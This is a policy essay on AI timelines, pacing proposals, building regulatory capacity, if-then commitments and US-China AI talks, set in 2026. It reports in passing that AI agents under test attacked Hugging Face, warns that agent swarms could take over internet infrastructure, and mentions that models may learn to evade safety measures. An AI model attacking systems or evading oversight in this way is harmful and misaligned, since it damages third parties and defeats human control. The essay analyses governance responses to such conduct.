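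Evidence from other companies suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. Naam made little use of data from Anthropic, which he says has released less detail than OpenAI, so his findings and METR's describe mostly different companies and don't directly conflict.

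The AI Futures Project first based its forecasts on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task AI can complete, measured in human working time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the speedup above normal is 0.5, and two doublings of that 0.5 would make them three times as fast. The new method made the forecasts only slightly shorter in August, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people made the judgments behind both methods.

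Toby Ord thinks people should stop arguing over short and long timelines and accept a wide range of dates. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but he gives a 20% chance that it arrives within five years and an 80% chance that it arrives in 3 to 100 years. In July he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that his median was still 2038, though that was before the Hugging Face attack and METR's report.

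In late July, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI system, which would have to pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in April and May about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050.

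The last column of the table converts these forecasts into rough values of f by spreading each probability evenly over the years it covers.

| Forecast | Event | Stated odds | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, if nobody slows progress | Over 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 50% by October 2032 | 8% |
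| Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over the world and doubling the rate of progress | 20% within five years, 50% by 2038 | 4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | About 40% by 2050 | Under 2% |

The 8% in the slower case is therefore close to the Metaculus forecast, and the 25% in the faster case is between the Metaculus and AI Futures Project forecasts. The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events, none of which exactly matches transformative AI. Ord's is probably the closest, whereas a superhuman AI researcher could exist for months or years before it changed the wider world.

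The value of f also depends on when the regime would be ready. Before the November update, Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Ord's breakdown of that forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. On those odds, a regime ready in January 2029 has a 72% chance of being in time, one ready in January 2033 has a 37% chance, and one ready in January 2037 has a 24% chance.

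Between 2029 and 2033, each year of earlier readiness adds almost 9 points to P. Between 2033 and 2037, it adds only about 3, because in most of the futures where the later regime fails, AI has arrived long before the regime is ready. With an early arrival date, speed is therefore very valuable for a rule that could be ready in a year or two, but much less valuable for a treaty that will take ten years.

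Ord applies similar reasoning to writing a book. He thinks it takes about five years to plan a book, publish it and see a real effect. Since he gives a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast would probably give up on writing the book. Ord advises governments to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but he suspects people already working on AI risk may be relying too heavily on early arrival.

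A person who can't decide between the model's two cases can average them. With equal weight on each, a year of earlier readiness is worth 0.33 points and the gain in quality about 0.38, so neither is clearly worth more. A year of faster research is worth at most 0.1 points.

### Moving the arrival date

A regime can also be ready in time because AI arrives later. If arrival moves back by a year and the readiness date stays the same, P rises by f, just as it would if the regime were ready a year earlier. The gain is again 0.16 points in the slower case and 0.5 in the faster one. Unlike a year of faster research, a year's delay brings the full gain whether research or political willingness would have come last, because it gives both more time.

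If AI research speeds up enough to bring arrival forward by a year, it cancels a year that lawmakers have saved. Politicians could also treat a one-year postponement as a reason to start a year later, and then P would not rise.

Postponement also gives people time to make AI safer, a benefit the model leaves out. In 2022 McAleese guessed that the first superintelligent AI would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built immediately, and that each year of technical safety research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. That is about six times the 0.16-point gain from giving the regime another year in the slower case. McAleese claimed only that his figure was within about a factor of ten of the truth.

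He compared it with the dangers that build up while people wait. Using Ord's estimates, he put natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 0.0001 percentage points a year, and nuclear war comes to about 0.001. Neither is a good reason to hurry. He thought synthetic biology was a much better reason, because it might give almost anyone the means to cause a catastrophe.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

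In July 2026, about a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research.

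The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says the signatories wanted the ability to brake if necessary, not a pause, and reports that some had doubts even about that. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take.

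A coordinated postponement therefore also depends on unfinished research. A company can slow its own work at any time, but the letter says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing those tools without waiting for the government. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing.

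Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says he became convinced by the recent acceleration in AI research and by the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposes three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they could check whether the companies kept their safety promises.
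- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models they had. He believes an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk, since current models show many of the failures researchers need to study. He expects most of the benefit to come from this technical research rather than from giving regulators more time. In the model's slower case, the time a two-year postponement gives regulators would add about 0.3 points.

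Amodei also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and by November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) had offered companies legal advice on this in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

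On November 30, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the speed limit might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

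Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which Amodei says may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. If that delayed transformative AI by six weeks, it would be worth about 0.06 points in the faster case and 0.02 in the slower one. The postponement will probably delay transformative AI by less than that, because Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects and its rivals have not stopped.

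A waiting period could have a larger effect because it applies to each new generation of models. If five generations separate today's models from transformative AI, a 14-day wait each time adds up to 70 days, and a 90-day wait adds up to almost 15 months. But companies might use the waits to prepare the next step, which would make the total delay shorter.

Many critics think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Paul Christiano, former head of AI safety at the US government's institute, wants a pause until researchers have made much more progress on alignment and security. Thezvi reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, hardly any regime will be ready in time without a delay, and the delays Amodei suggests are far too short.

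Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the American lead over China is large enough for more caution, and that Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included every country. His answer would show how much of the disagreement is about China and how much is about the benefits of AI. Such a pause looks unlikely for now. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the September proposal, and the Chinese response called it a "Cold War playbook".

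Thezvi also doubts that the measures would constrain companies much. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little, and evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that companies promised them, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators with partial access may still catch ordinary negligence, but they can't prove that a company is keeping to a speed limit.

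Others suspect a commercial motive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while calling for restraint. Anthropic sold the shares in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. A market leader could benefit from rules that hold back its rivals, or from seeming more responsible than they do. This is a good reason to examine who would gain from each rule, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Employees of several competing companies also signed the July letter.

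A longer halt might also delay arrival by less than it seems to. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, but he told Wiblin that one could backfire if it provoked a backlash, if computing power built up during it, or if many developers gathered just below the limit, ready to race when it lifted. If companies used the stored computing power to recover half of a lost year, the gain in the slower case would fall from 0.16 points to 0.08. Ord suggests that governments could prevent that buildup by also restricting the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. He thinks a moratorium might become easier to maintain over time, as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on its end.

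## Building capacity before the rules are settled

A delay in AI's arrival helps regulators only if they use the extra time to prepare, which is awkward when nobody knows what rules the technology will need. Radical optionality, the strategy that Winter and Bullock proposed in April 2026, is to build the capacity to regulate now and leave most decisions about what to forbid until later. They make four assumptions:

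- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to gain the benefits while limiting the risks.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
- Institutions that can provide this oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait for the technology to arrive.

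The last assumption has the best support, since most attempts to regulate AI so far have taken years. The assumption about oversight is modest. Winter and Bullock say heavy regulation of nuclear power arguably did great harm, but note that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. Even people who consider AI a normal technology want legal liability and standards for the companies that build it.

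Croy said that following Collingridge's advice to keep options open takes some foresight, and Winter and Bullock admit that they are making predictions too. But it is easier to foresee that a government will need people who can test AI models than to say which test result should lead to a ban.

In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) extends the ten years to about 15 and argues that even a small chance of transformative AI is enough to justify the strategy. "Radical" refers to how much governments should spend on it. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on measures that hardly burden companies, even those with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of working, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The programme pays for itself if, when it works, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.02 percentage points.

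But that calculation would justify many programmes, and it doesn't show which to start first. Winter and Bullock also want governments to spend political capital almost without limit, but a legislature that spends time on one bill has less for another.

### How each measure saves time

In the earlier example, the lead time was 72 months if the government waited for the law before setting standards and hiring staff. A government that already had the standards and staff would need 42 months, with 36 to pass the law and 6 to begin enforcing it. To reduce the lead time much further, it would have to shorten the 36 months of lawmaking, for example by granting some powers before anyone needs them.

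Other measures help people notice dangers sooner. Winter and Bullock distinguish *transparency requirements*, which make companies publish information, from *reporting requirements*, which make them send it to a government agency. Anyone can check a published document, but companies will leave out trade secrets and details that might help an attacker. A confidential report can include both, and an agency that handles such reports now will be better at reading and protecting them in a crisis.

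Reporting can also take little effort. The Biden administration proposed a rule to carry out its short-lived order on safety tests. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Companies asked for changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea.

Companies may fail to notice problems or choose not to report them. In September 2026, ten members of the House wrote that they could not rely on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Audits and whistleblowers are two remedies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect employees who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. American railway workers already have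 similar protection. Covering legal dangers matters for AI because so much of what could go wrong is legal. A protected OpenAI employee who saw the first signs of trouble in May could have warned a regulator weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the warning would have been useful only if the regulator had someone who understood it.

Government testing gives officials evidence that doesn't come from the companies, and practice at gathering it. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, goes further than Winter and Bullock. He wants an observatory that would use huge amounts of run-time computing to find out how dangerous the best models can be. Defenders would then have longer to prepare before dangerous abilities became cheap to use. He also wants a body that investigates AI accidents and near misses,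 as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aircraft.

Security standards preserve the government's options. If another country steals a model's weights, delaying the model's release achieves little. Winter and Bullock suggest voluntary standards that AI laboratories would have to meet to receive federal grants and contracts. The Pentagon already uses this method with its suppliers, but the method gives the government no leverage over companies that don't want its money.

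Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure, and they want governments to employ more experts than today's rules require. Pay is the obvious obstacle. Bullock mentions that Meta offered some researchers packages worth at least $1 billion. One $1 billion package would fund the American government's AI testing centre for a century at its current $10 million a year. Other proposals would therefore bring experts into government temporarily. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps that the government could call on in an emergency, and Watney adds that its members would need quick security clearances, partly because many leading researchers were born abroad. People who move between companies and government bring recent knowledge, but they may be lenient with a future employer.

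If an agency can update a law's definitions, the legislature doesn't have to pass a second law when the technology changes. The fixed cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would have required one. The EU's AI Act is only partly flexible. The European AI Office has considerable discretion over which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, but the Act itself fixes the rules to models rather than companies. When a developer modifies an existing model, it is often unclear whether the result is a new model with its own obligations, and the Office can't resolve that by changing a numerical threshold.

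### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a duty that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. Winter and Bullock suggest using such commitments to avoid imposing rigid rules too soon. Many companies' safety frameworks have this form, and a legislature could write one into law. The legislature would have to settle five things, shown here with an invented example about cyberattacks.

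| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Which capability matters | Breaking into a well-defended company network without human help |
| Which test and threshold show it | The model attacks copies of 20 real networks, and the rule applies once it breaks into two |
| Which safeguard the rule then requires | The model runs only on computers cut off from the internet, with staff who can stop it within an hour |
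| Who decides | A government testing office, within a month |
| What happens if the safeguard is missing | The developer must stop training and running the model until the safeguard is in place |

Two networks out of 20 may seem a low threshold, but the rule has to take effect before the model becomes dangerous. Suppose officials think a model is too dangerous to run without the safeguard once it can break into 40% of such networks, and success rates are rising by 5 percentage points a month. The office tests models every two months and takes a month to decide, and the developer needs three months to install the safeguard. Then

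threshold = danger level − monthly growth × (months between tests + months to decide + months to install),

which is 40 − 5 × 6, or 10%.

*Late tests* are the first way this can fail. If success rates rise by 10 points a month, the formula gives a threshold of −20%, so the developer has to install the safeguard before the model shows any skill at all. A test just before release is also too late for a model the company already uses internally. The test itself needs the same isolation that the rule requires, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test.

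Results are also open to dispute. A model that can break into 15% of networks will, by chance, break into fewer than two out of 20 in about 18% of tests. If the developer may run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the chance that the rule misses the model rises to 44%. Using 100 networks, with a threshold of ten, cuts the chance of a miss on a single run to about 6%, but building that many realistic networks costs more. The developer and the office may also disagree about how much help the model should get during the test. The rule therefore has to specify whether the safeguard applies during a dispute. If the safeguard doesn't apply, a developer can delay it for months by appealing.

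Developers may also move the thresholds that bind them. California's SB 53 lets them choose their own, and a company has the most reason to raise a threshold when its model is about to cross it. Companies have already withdrawn some of their voluntary pledges. A government agency is a better choice to set thresholds, although it may also be tempted to raise them if the government wants to use the model. One solution would be to let the agency lower a threshold immediately but raise it only after publishing its reasons and waiting a few months.

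A safeguard can become outdated. Watney recalls that two or three years ago, most people in AI safety wanted developers to train models on safety research so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that such material can teach models to evade the safety measures it describes. A law requiring this training would now require something that may do harm. It is probably safer to specify a result, such as no internet access, and leave the method to engineers.

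### Rules that expire

A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. According to Saxena, the Great American AI Act, the draft the FRONTIER Act came from, would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, and the block would have expired after three years unless Congress extended it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the American testing centre, but only for fiscal years 2027 to 2029.

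A sunset clause keeps an outdated rule from surviving through political inaction, but it also lets a useful rule expire if politicians don't renew it, and Congress often fails to act. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. A rule that comes up for renewal every three years, with a 70% chance of renewal each time, has only about a 34% chance of lasting beyond its ninth year.

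Sunset clauses suit burdensome restrictions based on today's guesses. They suit a testing office much less well, because skilled people are reluctant to join an organisation that may close. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in autumn 2026 under the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI, including how companies should report breaches. That is enough time to write advice but not to train inspectors. After the 120 days, the government may extend the group's work or move it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

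### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of whether companies follow their safety plans, but a company could pass by following a weak plan and still be dangerous. The bill would therefore have licensed *independent verification organisations* judge the plan itself. This stricter check would apply to companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a political commentary by amuse on X that is critical of the bill.

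Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this kind of verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for a new law, and that the government can revoke the licence of an unreliable verifier. But the developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies paid by the sellers of mortgage securities gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. A verifier of AI companies would have few possible customers, so it would have a strong reason not to offend any of them. The bill has rules on conflicts of interest and would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check every year whether the verifiers are independent and whether there are enough of them.

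amuse on X worries more about a shortage. If only three firms qualified and each took months to give an appointment, the delay could do the work of a ban. Representative Josh Gottheimer would have the government review the most advanced models itself. This would avoid a verifier's dependence on its customers, but the agency would need far more people than the American testing centre has.

Some writers think private organizations could handle most AI oversight. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete to oversee companies, and Dean Ball has a similar plan. Winter and Bullock reply that both plans depend on a competent government office to grant and revoke licences, and that a voluntary group can't compel a company that leaves. Their reply is convincing because, although OpenAI and Anthropic both promote outside evaluators,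 the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Private firms could supply most of the expertise, but a government would still need the power to overrule a company.

### The capacity that exists now

The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and develops voluntary standards. It was once the US AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The table compares it with its British and European counterparts and with a new group in the House of Representatives.

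| Body | Money | People | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | No permanent director in November 2026 | Tests models by voluntary agreement |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Roughly $80–100 million a year | More than three times CAISI's staff | No direct regulatory powers |
| European AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, many of whom did not work on safety | Can demand documents, test general-purpose models, have them withdrawn from the market and fine their developers |
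| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | No budget of its own | 29 members of Congress | Can hold briefings and propose laws |

The figure for the British institute's budget is an estimate based on three comparisons with CAISI's funding. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts the loan and says the British institute has almost six times as much, which implies nearly $90 million. Winter and Bullock say ten times.

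CAISI's funding is far below what its supporters in government think it needs. The 2026 budget deal gave its parent agency $55 million for AI research, including at most $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. Watney estimates that a centre able to carry out the Trump administration's AI plan would cost about $84 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the figure will be closer to $100 million, but his bill to make the centre permanent offers $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House rule stopped the committee from offering more, according to Transformer. Watney blames the shortage on inertia and low political priority, and hardly anyone publicly opposes testing.

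More money would not be enough by itself. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of that department, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that people close to the president shaped the decision and that CAISI's findings had little influence on it. The British institute cannot give orders either, but it has closer ties to the rest of its government. It also found several of the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic list in the documents they publish with their models. Those documents credit none of the weaknesses to CAISI.

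The European AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four, including the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power to fine began only in August 2026, and most of the companies the Office would need to inspect are American.

The House caucus began on November 19, 2026, with three co-chairs and 26 other founding members, including both main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Seven of the 26 are Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). Lau and colleagues describe it as a rapid-response body that will use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out what caused an incident. A caucus is an informal group and can't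 force a company to answer questions. It could still save Congress some time, since members who had already heard from experts would need less explanation when a bill reached them.

### The danger of misuse

Building the power to regulate may encourage governments to use it too soon. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this risk but reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposed measures only gather information. They also warn that an unprepared government may intervene more harshly and less competently. The export controls on Anthropic's models are some evidence for this, because the government intervened drastically while its own testing experts had only a marginal role. This is only one case, but it suggests that keeping an agency weak does not prevent a government from intervening.

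The reply is weaker for powers granted in advance, such as a dormant rule or the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model. These would save the most time, but they are also what critics fear. Winter and Bullock therefore can't fully claim that preparation saves as much time as advance powers do and is as harmless as gathering information.

Flexible powers may also weaken democratic control. An agency can act faster if it skips public comment on its rules, but then the public has less say. Winter and Bullock would limit what an agency may decide and have elected politicians oversee it. They argue that failing to prepare could lead to something even less democratic, such as a secret government project to build transformative AI. That is a fair point, but oversight only works if Congress can correct an agency, and Congress passes few laws. Sunset clauses on the agency's strongest powers would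 help, because the agency would have to persuade Congress to renew them.

Winter and Bullock take deliberate abuse by governments most seriously, and they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of it. Their example is a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, which would first require a reliable test for such refusals.

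They also think a government's skill at testing models is quite unlikely to contribute to bad outcomes. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt this. The White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, his former employer, according to Transformer. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. By November, officials there had been asked to report informally to the White House, and critics told Associated Press that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. A testing office can do harm by keeping quiet about a danger, or by treating one company more strictly than its rivals.

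Obernolte wants to establish the centre in law partly so that each new administration doesn't start its own agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A permanent centre would be harder to abolish, but a president could still choose its leaders. A legal duty to publish its findings, except details that would help attackers, would probably protect its independence more than permanence would.

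### When preparation is no longer enough

People who want strict rules now fear that preparation will replace them. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures have a realistic chance of passing, and that supporters of stricter rules can back them while campaigning for more. They also accept that preparation won't be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they don't specify what evidence would show this. A reader of Bullock's article called deciding when to exercise the option "the harder problem". Without agreement on that evidence, politicians can respond to every alarming event with more preparation.

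Building capacity before starting work on rules can make a government less likely to be ready in time. If a government spends two years building a testing office before it starts on binding rules, when it could have done both at once, the delay lowers its chance of being ready in time by about 16 percentage points in the slower case of the earlier model, and leaves it almost no chance in the faster case.

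Watney hopes to avoid such delays by having draft laws ready for moments when politicians suddenly want to act. Congress created NASA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and it reorganised domestic security after the September 11 attacks. The attack on Hugging Face was a smaller shock, but it partly tests this idea. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part, so Congress had a detailed text. In September the ten House members asked for immediate action, and the House then began a recess that lasted through the midterm elections. By December it had not voted on the bill.

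An if-then law could reduce this problem, because Congress would set the triggering condition before an emergency and developers would bear most of the burden only if their models met that condition. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model is similar, but the government can use it only after an official finding that a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom wants the bill to let the government act earlier by pressing companies to fix gaps in their safeguards as soon as someone identifies them.

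## Why governance can lag or fail despite good research

A sceptic could say the FRONTIER Act's failure to reach a vote is typical. Governments already know enough to make AI companies report accidents, contain dangerous models and let outsiders check their work. They mostly haven't, because the people who would lose from such rules can block, weaken or repeal them, and better research doesn't take that power away.

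If the sceptic is right, money for research would do more good if spent on political campaigns. The evidence covers four causes of failure: rivalry between countries and companies, domestic politics, unenforceable promises, and governments' tendency to act only after a shock.

### Rivalry between states

Nuclear weapons are probably the sceptic's best example. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat. Acheson gave the technical work to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, was its most influential member. The board finished in about two months.

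The consultants thought inspectors could not police a ban on nuclear weapons, because the same mines and plants can supply a power station or a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. They proposed instead that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Cheating would be easy to recognise, because any uranium mine outside the authority would break the rules. A government could still seize a plant on its own territory, but other countries would know at once and have time to respond before it could build many bombs.

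The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was technically strong, though it exaggerated how easily scientists could make nuclear fuel useless for weapons. Dafoe calls it the most serious plan for international control. He says that General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost scuttled the plan. He also says that Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it poorly.

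Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, which would have cost the Soviet Union its main protection at the UN. His plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the weapons first, which would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. In December 1946 ten countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

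In August 1945, months before the consultants met, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he probably would not have accepted any version. A better advocate might have kept the talks going longer. The two governments failed to agree even though the research was quick and good enough.

Dafoe draws a more hopeful lesson, that experts need to be ready to adapt their ideas to the negotiations and to have the negotiators' trust. That might have prevented Baruch's changes, but it wouldn't have given the Americans any influence over Stalin. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, however, Dafoe argued that once one group gains a military or economic advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose out. He also said that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas people already have. Both can be true if competition limits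 the possible outcomes and ideas help decide between those that remain.

In 2026, Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, argued that international AI governance risks failing because of conflicting interests, not a lack of foresight. The United States and China each want technological supremacy, and middle powers such as Britain are relying on AI for growth. Chatham House thinks that coordination is possible in narrow areas, but that binding limits on the most advanced AI may become feasible only after a crisis.

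### When research can change what rivals do

Whether research can help depends on why rivals won't cooperate. Suppose two countries can each either slow AI development or race. Each gets 3 units of benefit if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each therefore has a reason to promise to slow down and then race.

Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability q before it gains anything, and the other country then races as well. Cheating is worth

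4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q,

which is less than 3 once q exceeds one third. Research that raised q from 20% to 50%, perhaps by finding a way to tell from outside what a data centre is doing, could make an agreement stable. If winning the race were worth 10 instead of 4, q would have to exceed 78%. And if a government would rather race against an equally determined rival than have both slow down, even perfect inspection is useless.

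Research can also change what people want. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit them. By then manufacturers expected to be able to make substitutes, and American companies preferred international limits to national ones that would apply only to them. Safety methods that barely reduce AI developers' speed or their systems' performance could have a similar effect. But a country that slows its AI development may give up a military advantage, while countries that limited chlorofluorocarbons could still have working refrigerators.

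### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that their summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

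Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China opposed the restrictions and that Xi called for AI always to remain under human control.

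These agreements fit Chatham House's argument fairly well. Neither government has to slow down, and neither can easily check whether the other keeps a human in charge of its military systems. Public statements about the incident channel also did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The politicians agreed to the channel before anyone had supplied the technical details, so a team that drafted a workable list of reportable incidents could be very useful.

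### Repeal and preemption

Domestic politics can undo a rule even when complying with it costs almost nothing. President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI developers to report safety tests. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. Because his party opposed the order as a whole and nobody had to show that the reports did any harm, a study proving their value would probably not have saved the reporting requirement.

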